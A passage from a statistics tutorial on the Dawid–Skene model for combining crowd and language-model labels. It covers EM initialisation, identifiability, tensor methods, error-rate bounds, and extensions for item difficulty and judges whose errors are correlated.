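Because EM never lowers the likelihood, it can get stuck at a local optimum, a set of estimates that fits better than any nearby but is not the best overall. This happens in the five-item example if we start by giving C's label a 99 per cent probability on every item. EM then converges to an accuracy of 1 for C, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and gives every item C's label. The observed labels are less than half as probable under these estimates as under the solution that favours B's labels, but no small change to the estimates improves the fit.

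EM makes no progress if it starts by giving every class probability 1/K on every item. The M-step then estimates the same distribution of an annotator's reports for every true class, so all the rows of their confusion matrix are equal. Every annotator looks like a spammer, whose labels don't depend on the true class, and the E-step returns 1/K again. This point is a saddle of the likelihood, so a small change to the estimates could let the likelihood rise. According to Sinha and colleagues, Dawid and Skene knew of the problem.

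Vote shares avoid the saddle and are usually a sensible starting guess, as long as most annotators are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* also starts from vote shares for its panels of language-model judges, but keeps them between 0.001 and 0.999 so that a unanimous vote isn't treated as certain at the start. The GitHub study, which had only two models per item, used 400 human-labelled examples to set the initial matrices and prevalences. A spectral method can also compute a starting point from patterns of agreement between annotators.

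*Unequal Voices* (2025) fits a related model, which separates ambiguous items from clear ones, by running EM first from expert-labelled items and then from several random starts, and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood. The Dawid–Skene model needs one more step, because swapping the class names throughout gives exactly the same likelihood, so a random start may return every label reversed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the version that agrees better with the majority votes.

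### Hard assignment and Fast Dawid–Skene

Much of EM's slowness comes from keeping fractional labels. Fast Dawid–Skene, a version by Sinha and colleagues, assigns each item entirely to its most probable class after every E-step, so the M-step counts whole items. Classification EM used the same idea for clustering in 1992.

This version never lowers the joint probability of the reports and the assigned labels. The items can be labeled in only finitely many ways, so that probability stops rising after a finite number of rounds. Like ordinary EM, this version can stop at a local optimum.

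On the five items, hard assignment stops almost immediately. The majority labels are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, the same as B's reports, so the first M-step gives B an accuracy of 1. Ordinary EM took 20 rounds to reach 0.999. Hard assignment is faster here because it treats the majority label for item 5 as certain from the start.

Sinha and colleagues compared Fast Dawid–Skene with the ordinary version on seven datasets. The fast version ran between 2.7 and 7.8 times as fast. A round takes about as long in both versions, so the speedup comes from needing fewer rounds. Accuracy was similar on most of the datasets. On LabelMe, which has eight classes and at most three annotators per item, the fast version was less accurate than the ordinary one but clearly better than majority vote. On the BM dataset, it did slightly worse than majority vote.

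They also tried a hybrid that starts with fractional labels and switches to hard ones when the prevalences have nearly stopped changing. It took between a fifth and two-thirds as long as ordinary EM and reached almost the same likelihood.

Speed matters little for a single batch of a few thousand items, because all the versions finish in seconds. It is more useful when labels keep arriving. In a test with arriving labels on 4,968 items, the fast version needed four rounds and was right on 90.6 per cent of items, while the ordinary version needed 26 rounds and was right on 90.9 per cent.

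Ordinary EM reached a higher likelihood than Fast Dawid–Skene on all seven datasets, but its labels weren't always better. In a separate test where an item could belong to several classes, Sinha and colleagues treated each class as its own yes-or-no question. Fast Dawid–Skene got 94.1 per cent right, compared with 88.7 per cent for ordinary EM.

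## When the parameters can be recovered, and how fast errors fall

In the five-item example, two opposite accounts of the annotators fitted the labels equally well. That may be because there were only 15 labels, but some ambiguities remain however many items the buyer adds. A model's parameters are identifiable if no two sets of values predict the same labels with the same frequencies. Otherwise, more items will make the estimated frequencies more accurate but won't determine the parameters.

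Labels from only two annotators are not enough to determine how accurate each one is. Suppose they agree on 58 per cent of items, and each uses both labels equally often. One might be right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Or both might be right 70 per cent of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 is also 0.58. Labelling more items would give a more precise estimate of the agreement rate, but it would not show which case is true.

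Counting the unknowns also shows that two annotators are too few. With two classes, the unknowns are one prevalence and two error rates per annotator, so two annotators have five. Their labels can form four combinations, but the frequencies must add up to 1, so only three are independent. Three annotators have seven unknowns and eight label combinations, which give seven independent frequencies. For K classes, two annotators have K(K − 1) more unknowns than independent frequencies, which is the number of free parameters in one confusion matrix.

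### Recovering seven unknowns from seven numbers

Equal counts don't guarantee a solution, but here there is one, and we can find it by hand. Suppose 20 per cent of images are objectionable. Annotator A flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the clean ones. The corresponding rates are 70 and 20 per cent for B, and 60 and 10 per cent for C. The buyer knows none of this and sees only the flags, which reduce to seven numbers:

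- The annotators' overall flag rates are 0.26, 0.30 and 0.20.
- The covariance of two annotators is the rate at which both flag an image, minus the product of their separate rates. It is 0.064 for A and B, 0.064 for A and C, and 0.040 for B and C.
- The three-way moment is the average product of all three annotators' deviations from their own flag rates. It is 0.0192.

Write ρ for the share of objectionable images and d for the gap between an annotator's flag rates on objectionable and clean images. If errors are conditionally independent, the covariance of A and B is ρ(1 − ρ) d_A d_B, and the three-way moment is ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − 2ρ) d_A d_B d_C. Dividing the three-way moment by the square root of the product of the covariances cancels the gaps:

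(1 − 2ρ)/√(ρ(1 − ρ)) = 0.0192/√(0.064 × 0.064 × 0.040) = 1.5

The solution is ρ = 0.2. The covariances also give ρ(1 − ρ) d_A² = 0.064 × 0.064/0.040 = 0.1024, so d_A is 0.8. Since A flags 26 per cent of all images, A must flag 10 per cent of the clean ones and 90 per cent of the others. The same steps recover the rates for B and C.

The calculation fails if one of the three annotators is a spammer, because a spammer's covariance with everyone else is zero. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that three annotators are enough to recover the parameters for any number of classes if their confusion matrices are nonsingular, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

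They also give a weaker condition, due to Kruskal. An annotator's Kruskal rank is the largest number r such that every set of r rows of their confusion matrix is linearly independent. With K classes, the sum of r − 1 over all annotators must be at least 2K − 1. A spammer adds 0 to this sum because all the rows of a spammer's matrix are identical. With five classes the sum must be at least 9. Two annotators with nonsingular matrices contribute 8, so a third is enough if no two rows of their matrix are identical.

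### Label swapping

The square root in the calculation could also have been negative. If all three gaps are negative, the same seven numbers give ρ = 0.8, and A flags 10 per cent of the objectionable images and 90 per cent of the clean ones. This is the original solution with the class names swapped, the same ambiguity that can make EM return every label reversed. With K classes there are always K! equally good solutions, or 120 for five classes.

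No number of labels can settle which class names are right, so the buyer must assume something about the annotators. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, assume that average accuracy on two-class items is above one half. They suggest we could also define the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. This definition makes the assumption safe, but any mistake that most people share then counts as the truth.

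With more classes, the average annotator has to be better than chance at each of them. *Spectral Methods meet EM*, by Zhang and colleagues, splits the annotators into three groups and assumes that, in each group, the average probability of the correct label is higher than that of any particular wrong one. Individual annotators may do worse than chance, but the assumption can fail for a class that people usually mistake for its neighbour. In the 1979 fit, Anaesthetist 1 rates class 4 patients as 3 more often than as 4. If a whole group did the same, a method that names each row of the confusion matrix after its largest entry would mislabel the class 4 row as class 3.

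### Two language models and 400 human labels

People do fit the Dawid–Skene model to two annotators. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, two language models sorted 35,278 code comments that mention AI tools into six types of programming task, plus a class for false positives. With seven classes, the Dawid–Skene model has 90 unknown parameters, but the two sets of labels supply only 48 independent numbers. The language models disagreed on a third of the comments (11,781), and their labels alone cannot show which one to trust.

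EM takes its starting values from 400 human-labelled comments, which supply the information that a third annotator otherwise would. But many sets of matrices fit the models' labels equally well, and the one EM reaches depends on the starting values and the prior. The starting values for rare classes are unreliable. Only 16 of the 500 human-labelled comments concerned documentation, so the 400 used for fitting contained about 13.

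On the remaining 100 human-labelled comments, the combined labels agreed fairly well with the human labels. Gwet's AC1, an agreement score that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 for the type of task and 0.81 for a separate set of labels describing what the AI had contributed.

The results for false positives are harder to trust. These are comments that mention an AI tool although nobody used one, such as a comment saying that code was "written by" a person called Claude. The human annotators had removed such comments from their sample and replaced them, so neither the 400 nor the 100 contained any. But the fit put 7,697 comments, more than a fifth of the total, in that class. The estimated error rates for the class therefore come from the prior and the two models' labels, and the test on 100 comments can't check them.

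### Moments, tensors and a starting point for EM

With more than two classes, the same idea needs some linear algebra. Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Split the annotators at random into three groups. For each item, record the share of each group that chose each label. A group then behaves like a single annotator whose confusion matrix is the average of its members' matrices.
2. For each pair of groups, multiply every label share in one by every label share in the other, and average over the items. This gives a K × K table of second moments. Doing the same with all three groups gives a K × K × K array of third moments, called a tensor. If the groups err independently, the tensor is a sum of K terms, one for each class. Each term is the class's prevalence times the product of the three groups' rows for that class.
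3. Use the second moments to convert two groups' label shares into the form they would have had if they came from the third group. Each term of the tensor now contains the same row three times.
4. Rescale the axes so that the rows for different classes, suitably weighted, become perpendicular vectors of length 1. This step is called whitening.
5. Start with a random vector, multiply the tensor by it twice, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. The vector converges to one of the perpendicular ones. The factor by which the tensor stretches it is 1/√ρₖ, which gives the prevalence, and undoing the whitening gives the row. Repeating the search finds the other classes.
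6. Name each row after its largest entry. Then average the products of one annotator's labels with another group's label shares. This average equals the annotator's matrix multiplied by quantities that are now known, so a matrix inversion recovers it.

EM then starts from these matrices. The third moments are necessary because many different sets of rows produce the same table of second moments.

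Ibrahim and colleagues describe one exception, a method that splits the annotators into two groups and uses only pairs. It works if each group has, for every class, someone who gives that label only to items of that class. Pairs need less data than trios because they have fewer possible combinations of labels. With five classes, a pair has 25 and a trio has 125.

The one-coin model also requires only the agreement rates between pairs of annotators. With two classes, annotators with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree at a rate of ½ + 2(p₁ − ½)(p₂ − ½). In the first example, the careful annotator agreed with each careless one on 58 per cent of items, and the careless ones agreed with each other on 52 per cent. The products (p₁ − ½)(p₂ − ½) for the three pairs are therefore 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, so the careful annotator's accuracy is ½ + √(0.04 × 0.04/0.01) = 0.9.

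Zhang and colleagues prove that if the starting matrices are close enough to the truth and there are enough annotators and items, a single round of EM will probably label every item correctly. The proof needs a great many items, and the number grows with the fifth power of the number of classes and the inverse thirteenth power of a measure of how well the groups tell the classes apart. Halving that measure multiplies the requirement by 8,192.

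In practice the method works with far less data, but so does starting from majority vote. In a simulation where 100 annotators each labelled about a fifth of 1,000 two-class items, EM mislabelled 7.64 per cent of the items after the tensor start and 7.65 per cent after the majority start. Majority vote alone mislabelled 18.85 per cent. On five real datasets, the two starts gave error rates within about one percentage point of each other.

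In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), EM on 19,033 document judgements took 920 seconds when started from the tensor method's estimates, with an error rate of 29.6 per cent, and 3.2 seconds when started from majority vote, with an error rate of 30.0 per cent. Ibrahim and colleagues cite results from this comparison as evidence that identifiability guarantees matter. That seems to overstate the evidence, since on the three datasets they show, the best method with a guarantee beats EM started from majority vote by less than one percentage point.

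### How fast errors fall with more annotators

How many annotators does a given accuracy require? *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, by Gao and Zhou, gives an answer for the one-coin model with two classes, when all J annotators label every item. With high probability, the share of items that projected EM gets wrong is at most

exp(−½ · J · max(ν, D))

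Here ν is the average of (2p − 1)² over the annotators, where p is an annotator's accuracy. Someone who guesses contributes 0, and someone who is always right, or always wrong, contributes 1. To get D, take p or 1 − p for each annotator, whichever is larger, and call the average μ. Then D = (2μ − 1) log(μ/(1 − μ)), using natural logarithms. (The proof caps very high accuracies slightly below 1 when it computes μ.)

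ν is larger than D when a few experts work among many guessers, but D is larger when all the annotators are very accurate. For example, if every annotator is right 99 per cent of the time, ν is 0.96 and D is 4.5.

Suppose there are 50 annotators, of whom 10 are right 90 per cent of the time and 40 guess. Then ν = 10 × 0.64/50 = 0.128, while μ is 0.58 and D is only 0.05. The bound is exp(−3.2), or about 4 per cent. A majority vote would be wrong on about 11 per cent of items. A vote with the best possible weights, which ignore the guessers, would be wrong on about 0.09 per cent.

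This calculation only illustrates the formula, because this crowd can't meet all the theorem's conditions. One condition is that J × ν must be at least the logarithm of the product of the number of annotators and the number of items. Here J × ν is 6.4, which allows at most 12 items. Another condition, on the cap that projected EM applies to its estimates, would require about 17 million items. To satisfy both, a buyer would need about 170 annotators with the same mix of abilities, each labelling about 17 million items.

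The theorem also assumes that average accuracy is above one half, which rules out label swapping, and that the classes differ in size. Gao and Zhou get their starting estimates from how often each annotator uses each label. If the classes are equally common, every annotator in the one-coin model uses each label half the time, whatever their accuracy. Starting from pairwise agreement avoids this problem.

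Gao and Zhou also prove that no method can do much better, but the constant in the exponent of their lower limit is at least 12 times the ½ in their upper limit. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, closed this gap. As the number of annotators grows, the lowest possible error rate behaves like exp(−S), where S is the sum of −log(2√(p(1 − p))) over the annotators. A guesser adds nothing to S, and someone who is right 90 per cent of the time adds 0.51. For the crowd of 50, exp(−S) is 0.6 per cent, a much tighter bound than 4 per cent. Reaching 1 per cent would take nine such experts, regardless of the number of guessers.

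Their result also covers full confusion matrices. The exponent then depends on the two classes that the crowd as a whole finds hardest to tell apart, so hiring people who are good at the easy distinctions doesn't help much.

Majority vote has a smaller exponent unless all the annotators are equally accurate. For the crowd of 50, its exponent is 0.73 instead of 5.1, so it would need about seven times as many annotators for the same guarantee.

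Gao and Zhou also work out how many experts majority vote needs when everyone else guesses. If 100 of 10,000 annotators are experts who are always right, the majority is wrong on about 16 per cent of items. With only 20 experts, it is wrong on about 42 per cent. Majority vote's error goes to zero only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the crowd's size. The Dawid–Skene error falls exponentially with the number of experts.

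All of these rates assume conditional independence. The language models in Kohli's panel shared many of their mistakes, so adding more models like them would not reduce the error nearly as fast.

### When there are two kinds of item

Gao and Zhou also measure the harm done when the Dawid–Skene estimator relies on specialists outside their specialty. In their example with two types of item, half the annotators are right 80 per cent of the time on the first type and guess on the second, while the other half do the reverse. The first type is twice as common, so the estimator gives more weight to the annotators who specialise in it.

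They prove that, with at least 30 per cent probability, the share of errors is at least 1/(8√N), where N is the number of items. Majority vote's error is at most exp(−J/25), with a probability that approaches 1 as the crowd grows.

With 10,000 items, the lower limit on the error is only 0.125 per cent, or about a dozen wrong labels. The bound for majority vote falls below that only with about 170 annotators on every item, which few buyers could afford. The theorem still rules out an exponential rate, because hiring more annotators does not remove this limit. The estimator's error may well be higher than the limit, but the proof doesn't show by how much.

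*A Provably Improved Algorithm for Crowdsourcing with Hard and Easy Tasks* (Kong, Mandal and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem comes from using a single set of weights for every item. Even with the best single set, chosen with knowledge of all the accuracies, the type of item it handles worse limits how low the error rate can go. In Gao and Zhou's example, a buyer who knew each item's type and weighted the votes accordingly would need fewer than half as many annotators to reach the same error rate.

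Their algorithm tries to discover the types by measuring how similarly the annotators labelled each pair of items and using the main pattern in those similarities to separate easy items from hard ones. It then fits a Dawid–Skene model to each group. They prove that this beats any single set of weights when there are enough annotators and the types differ enough to separate. The proof requires one type to be harder for the crowd as a whole, so it does not cover Gao and Zhou's two equally difficult specialties.

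### How many labels each item needs

Few buyers have every annotator label every item. Karger and colleagues study the more usual arrangement, in which each item goes to a few annotators, each annotator labels a small batch, and the buyer never sees the same person again. They assume two classes and the one-coin model, and measure the crowd's quality by q, the expected value of (2p − 1)² for a newly arrived annotator, which is the same quantity as ν.

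To reach an error rate of ε, their method needs at most (32/q) log(2/ε) labels per item, provided there are enough items and the batches are not too small. For the least favourable crowd with a given q up to 2/3, every method needs at least (1/2q) log(1/2ε) labels per item. In that crowd, a share q of the annotators are always right and the rest guess. Some items go only to guessers, and even a buyer who knows which annotators are always right can only guess the answers to those items.

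If q is 0.128 and the target is 1 per cent, the two formulas give 1,325 and 16 labels per item. That range is too wide for planning a budget, but both numbers are proportional to 1/q, so a good method needs twice as many labels if q halves. For the crowds that suit majority vote least, the number it needs is proportional to 1/q², so halving q quadruples it.

The method assigns items to annotators at random and then, much like EM, alternates between scoring items and scoring annotators. It weights an annotator's label on an item using only that person's labels on other items, so that no label counts as evidence of its own reliability.

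This works only if the buyer can learn enough about each annotator. If each item gets ℓ labels and each annotator labels r items, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² must be greater than 1. For example, if q is 0.128 and each item gets five labels, each annotator must label at least 17 items. In simulations by Karger and colleagues, neither their method nor EM did better than majority vote below this threshold. They also had 28 people on Mechanical Turk make 50 colour comparisons, and estimated q at about 0.175. The formula predicted an advantage over majority vote from about five labels per item, but the advantage appeared at about eight.

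Karger and colleagues prove that looking at the first answers and sending the doubtful items out again cannot improve on the 1/q scaling for the least favourable crowd, as long as annotators don't come back. It can help with particular crowds. If some annotators are perfect and the rest guess, the buyer can send the same large batch to one newcomer after another until two of them agree on every item, which two guessers would almost never do. Being able to rehire good annotators would help more, so Karger and colleagues recommend building a reputation system.

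The algorithm by Karger and colleagues had been proved optimal, but it did poorly on real data in tests by Zhang and colleagues. It mislabelled 39.8 per cent of 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 10.3 per cent for majority vote and 7.1 per cent for EM. On the document judgements it was wrong 52 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that real crowds don't meet the algorithm's idealised assumptions.

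## Models that relax the Dawid–Skene assumptions

Real crowds depart from the Dawid–Skene assumptions in several ways, and statisticians have built a different model for most of these departures. Most of these models have more unknowns to estimate from the same labels. Some also need an assumption that can't be tested with the labels.

### Too few labels per annotator

The general model needs enough labels from each annotator to estimate a whole confusion matrix, and crowd workers rarely supply that many. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) uses four datasets in which the median annotator labelled between 13 and 20 items. In the sparsest, which comes from an online game with four classes, each player's matrix has 12 free entries and the median player supplied 13 labels.

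A fixed prior keeps such estimates away from 0 and 1, but the buyer has to guess how good annotators usually are. A hierarchical model estimates this from the crowd. In the version that Paun and colleagues describe, annotator j's matrix is

Cʲ(k, l) ∝ exp(bʲ(k, l)), with bʲ(k, l) drawn from Normal(m(k, l), s(k, l))

Here m is the crowd's typical tendency to report l when the truth is k, and s measures how much annotators differ in that tendency. The model estimates nearly the same matrix for every annotator when s is small, and keeps each estimate close to the annotator's own counts when s is large.

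For example, suppose each annotator has a single accuracy, the crowd averages 80 per cent, and annotators differ little enough that this average counts as much as 20 extra labels. An annotator who is right on 3 items out of 5 then has an estimated accuracy of (3 + 16)/(5 + 20) = 76 per cent, while one who is right on 300 out of 500 has an estimated accuracy of 61 per cent.

The population distribution adds 2K² unknowns for K classes, or 32 for four classes, however many annotators there are. Computation is a bigger problem than the extra unknowns, because standard optimisation methods handle hierarchical models badly. Like a fixed prior, the model can also make a contrarian who has given few labels look like a typical annotator.

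Another solution is to use a smaller matrix. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that on each item an annotator either gives the true label, with probability θⱼ, or spams. A spamming annotator draws a label from a personal distribution ξⱼ that has nothing to do with the item. The confusion matrix is therefore

Cʲ(k, l) = θⱼ·[k = l] + (1 − θⱼ)·ξⱼ(l)

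where [k = l] is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. This takes K parameters per annotator instead of K(K − 1), or 5 instead of 20 with five classes. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, makes a similar saving for language models that rate on an ordered scale.

With two classes, any annotator who is better than chance fits the MACE formula exactly, so a low θⱼ is not evidence of spamming. The annotator who rarely flagged a clean image but missed half the objectionable ones has rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.5). MACE fits these rows with θⱼ = 0.45, which would mean that the annotator looked at 45 per cent of the images and answered "clean" on 91 per cent of the rest. But somebody who studied every image and overlooked the subtle cases would have the same matrix.

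With more than two classes, the formula cannot represent mistakes that depend on the true class. The anaesthetists' errors were mostly one step along the scale, and MACE would have to treat those as spam. Hovy and colleagues concede that annotators who try are not always right, but they accept the simplification because a model with many parameters can fit coincidences in the labels.

They also tried a prior that favours values of θⱼ near 0 or 1, because they thought almost all annotators either try or don't. With this prior and a different fitting method, the correlation between θⱼ and annotators' real accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.90 on one dataset but barely changed on two others.

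### Items of unequal difficulty

As the murky cat photographs showed, the Dawid–Skene model is too confident about hard items. GLAD, a model for two classes from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gives each annotator an ability aⱼ and each item an easiness bᵢ, which is always positive:

P(annotator j is right on item i) = 1/(1 + exp(−aⱼbᵢ))

As bᵢ approaches zero, everyone's chance of being right approaches one half. A contrarian has a negative aⱼ.

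The log odds that an annotator is right are aⱼbᵢ, so a hard item reduces the weight of every annotator's vote by the same factor. In the earlier dispute between one careful annotator and two careless ones, the odds were 4 to 1 for the careful annotator's label. If the item is four times as hard, the odds fall to 1.4 to 1, still in favor of the same label. For given abilities and equally common classes, difficulty changes only how sure the buyer should be of the label.

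It can still improve the labels, because it changes the estimates of ability. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 annotators on 1,000 images, half of them easy enough that everyone was right. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 54 per cent. A good annotator's vote on a hard image should therefore count for about 18 bad ones. If we average over all the images, the accuracies are 97.5 and 77 per cent, and a good vote counts for only three bad ones. GLAD mislabelled 4.5 per cent of the images, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4 per cent and majority vote 11.2 per cent. (The paper gives 25 good annotators for every bad one, but majority vote would then almost never fail. The errors fit the opposite ratio.)

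GLAD adds a difficulty parameter for every item, so collecting more items doesn't make the difficulties easier to estimate. With three labels per item, each estimate depends largely on the prior.

GLAD also can't describe a misleading item. The black cat that people took for a deer was worse than a coin flip even for competent annotators. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* handles this case by giving each item a confusion table of its own:

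P(annotator j reports l on item i | true label k) ∝ exp(σⱼ(k, l) + τᵢ(k, l))

Here σⱼ describes the annotator and τᵢ the item. If every τᵢ is zero, the model reduces to Dawid–Skene. The item's term is added to the annotator's log odds instead of multiplying them, so it can push a good annotator's chance of being correct below one half. Someone who recognises 90 per cent of ordinary cats has log odds of 2.2. If a photograph shifts the log odds by 3 towards "deer", the chance of "cat" drops to 31 per cent.

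The formula comes from assuming that, for any proposed set of true labels, annotators' reports are as random as the observed pattern of confusions for each annotator and each item allows. The method then chooses the true labels for which these reports are least random. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* also proves that this is the only model in which a comparison of two items' difficulty does not depend on who labelled them.

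An item's table has K(K − 1) free entries, often more than the item has labels. If these entries were unconstrained, the same votes could fit either a clear deer or a very misleading cat. The method therefore penalises large values of σ and τ, and the buyer has to choose the strength of the penalties.

### Using what is in the item

All the models so far ignore the item itself. If two mammograms have the same labels from the same radiologists, the Dawid–Skene model gives them the same probability of cancer, even if one shows an obvious tumour.

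Raykar and colleagues replace the prevalence with a classifier that predicts the true label from the item's features xᵢ, such as measurements of a lesion. For two classes, the log odds of class 1 are

w·xᵢ + c + Σⱼ yᵢⱼ[logit(αⱼ) + logit(βⱼ)]

where yᵢⱼ is 1 if annotator j reported class 1 and 0 otherwise, and logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). The annotator's accuracy is αⱼ on class 1 and βⱼ on class 2. The classifier's weights are w, and c is a constant. The classifier in effect casts one more vote. If it gives an item a 10 per cent chance of being in class 1, the disputed case with odds of 4 to 1 becomes 4 to 9, and the majority's label wins after all.

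EM fits the classifier and the annotators' accuracies together. The E-step combines the classifier's prediction with the labels to estimate each item's class probabilities. The M-step re-estimates the accuracies by counting, as before, and retrains the classifier on the current probabilities. A classifier that accepts only definite labels can train on copies of each item, so that an item with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 becomes eight examples of class 1 and two of class 2.

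The classifier adds one parameter per feature, which is a small addition if there are many items with informative features. But it learns from the annotators' labels, so if they all make the same mistake on images with a certain texture, it will learn that mistake too, and its predictions will seem to confirm their labels.

This model lets content affect the probable label, but it still assumes that an annotator's errors depend only on the true class. The two-type model by Kong and colleagues relaxes that assumption but requires estimating a second accuracy for each annotator. The best annotator on one type of item can then be the worst on the other. GLAD can't represent this because it ranks annotators in the same order on every item. Kong and colleagues recommend testing whether the types can be inferred from the labels before splitting the items.

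### Errors that annotators share

Copying is the simplest kind of dependence. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A, B and C label independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, and D copies C. If A and B report class 1 while C and D report class 2, the odds should be 7 to 3 in favour of class 1, because D's report adds no information. A buyer who knows everyone's accuracy but treats D as independent gets even odds.

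The problem gets worse if the buyer estimates the accuracies. D always agrees with C, so C's labels win more often and look more accurate. If there are many items and EM starts from vote shares, the one-coin model estimates the accuracy of C and D as 0.79 after one round, 0.91 after two and 0.99 after three. Over the same rounds, its estimate for A and B drops from 0.69 to 0.58. A vote from C or D then has about 14 times the weight of a vote from A or B.

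EM converges to an estimated accuracy of 1 for C and D. It returns C's labels for every item, each with a probability close to 1, and 70 per cent of them are correct. Majority vote, with ties broken at random, is correct for 74 per cent of items, and would be correct for 78 per cent if the buyer dropped D.

Loose coordination among annotators is harder to spot than exact copying. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* uses the fact that the agreement rates of independent annotators follow a restricted pattern, whatever their confusion matrices. The method separates out the annotators who don't fit the pattern, combines their labels, and treats the result as a single annotator. It needs more than K² honest annotators, so at least five for two classes and 26 for five classes. To determine which group to trust, it also needs either one annotator known to be honest or an honest majority.

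Language models used as judges share errors more diffusely, through similar training data and designs. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe such judges with a model that physicists developed for magnets. For a yes-or-no question, let vⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. Then

P(votes | true answer y) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼ(y)vⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ Wⱼₖ(y)vⱼvₖ)

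The h terms describe how readily each judge says yes. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to say yes together. If all couplings are zero, the model is the two-class Dawid–Skene model.

If the couplings between judges are the same for both true answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, though fitting the couplings changes the weights. If they differ, the best rule also has a term for each pair of judges, because whether two judges agree is then itself evidence about the true answer.

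In an example by Balasubramanian and colleagues, judges 1 and 3 usually vote together and judge 2 usually differs from them. Judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. If we use each judge's true error rates but assume the judges err independently, the probability of yes is 97 per cent. Under the model that generated the votes, it is 4 per cent. This combination of votes is rare whichever answer is true, but it is 25 times rarer when the answer is yes than when it is no.

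The reversal is large, but the example is extreme. Judges 1 and 3 are wrong more than 80 per cent of the time, and these votes would occur on about one item in 400. Over all items, assuming independence reduces accuracy from 86.2 to 83.8 per cent.

The buyer also couldn't estimate those couplings from the votes of three judges, which are only just enough to fit the Dawid–Skene model. Six judges give 63 independent vote frequencies, which is more than the number of unknowns in the Dawid–Skene model (13), the model with shared couplings (28) or the model with separate couplings for each answer (43). Computing the probabilities exactly requires summing over every possible combination of votes, 64 for six judges and more than a million for 20. Approximations avoid this, but the optimality proofs by Balasubramanian and colleagues don't yet cover them.

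If a few hidden influences cause most of the dependence, we can model those instead of every pair of judges. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that a judge's score depends on the answer's quality and on confounders such as its length or style. Two confounders acting on 20 judges take 40 parameters, compared with 190 for all the pairs.

For numerical scores, CARE starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of judges is related once we account for the other judges. It splits this matrix into two parts:

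Θ = S − L

S is sparse and contains the direct links between particular judges. L has low rank, with one dimension for each hidden influence, including quality. For yes-or-no labels, CARE uses S to find three groups of judges that are roughly independent given quality and the confounder. It then applies the kind of tensor decomposition that can also supply starting values for EM.

Neither method can identify from the scores alone which hidden influence is quality. By default, CARE assumes that quality is the influence that accounts for the most shared variation. If every judge rewards length more consistently than quality, CARE will report length as quality. A small set of human ratings can show which influence is quality, but then the buyer needs some known answers.

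The factors that CARE sets aside sometimes look like biases. On a set of reviews of machine-learning papers, the first factor correlated at 0.49 with review length. On a dataset about the safety of responses, the strongest such correlation was only 0.12, so it is much less clear what that factor represents.

### Items without a single true label

All these models still explain disagreement by supposing that an annotator is wrong. Paun and colleagues cite several studies in which even experts disagreed so much that it is doubtful whether a gold standard exists. Raykar and colleagues note that sometimes even a biopsy can't settle whether a lesion is cancerous.

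The toxicity data that Balasubramanian and colleagues use show the problem. A comment's "true" label is toxic if at least half of its human annotators called it toxic. Half of the 4,000 comments were chosen by design from those that between 25 and 75 per cent of annotators called toxic, so at least a quarter of the annotators disagreed with the "true" label on each of these comments.

The Dawid–Skene model can turn a split among annotators into near-certainty about the label. If seven of ten annotators call a comment toxic, and the model estimates everyone's accuracy at 80 per cent, the odds that the comment is toxic are 4⁷/4³ = 256 to 1. If 70 out of 100 call it toxic, the odds are about 10²⁴ to 1. But if the other 30 per cent have a different standard for what is offensive, more annotators should make us surer of the 70–30 split, not of the comment's toxicity. The model would also assign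 lower accuracy to people in a consistent minority, however carefully they had read the comments.

Defenders can reply that a lot of disagreement is error. Some people always click the first option, and a method that preserved every dissenting label would preserve theirs too. A website also has to decide whether to remove a comment, so somebody must reduce the labels to one answer. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* adds a term that favours less certain labels, so that the buyer can send an item with evenly spread probabilities to an expert. This helps if the expert can resolve the question, but not if experts disagree as well.

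Paun and colleagues offer a better defence by testing the model without a gold standard. They hide a fifth of each annotator's labels, fit the model to the rest, and measure the probability it assigns to the hidden labels. A model can pass this test even if its classes are only a convenient summary of how people label, so passing doesn't show that the majority is right about what is offensive.

I think the single-label assumption is reasonable when the annotators are trying to report the same fact, or when the buyer has chosen to follow the majority's standard. It is much harder to defend when the buyer wants to know what people think. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a scale of quality, but its ranking model still assumes that all the judges are trying to recover the same order.

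## How well the model aggregates labels from crowds and from language models

The Dawid–Skene model can give better labels than a majority vote even when its assumptions are wrong. With labels from human crowds, it gains a few percentage points over the vote on some datasets and only ties with it on many others.

### Crowds of people

For their word-sense study, Passonneau and Carpenter took about 1,000 sentences for each of 45 English words. They had 228 workers on Mechanical Turk choose the dictionary sense that fitted each sentence, and collected up to 25 labels per sentence. Trained students had already labelled most of these sentences, usually one student per sentence. The crowd's labels cost about 33 cents per sentence and the students' about 70 cents.

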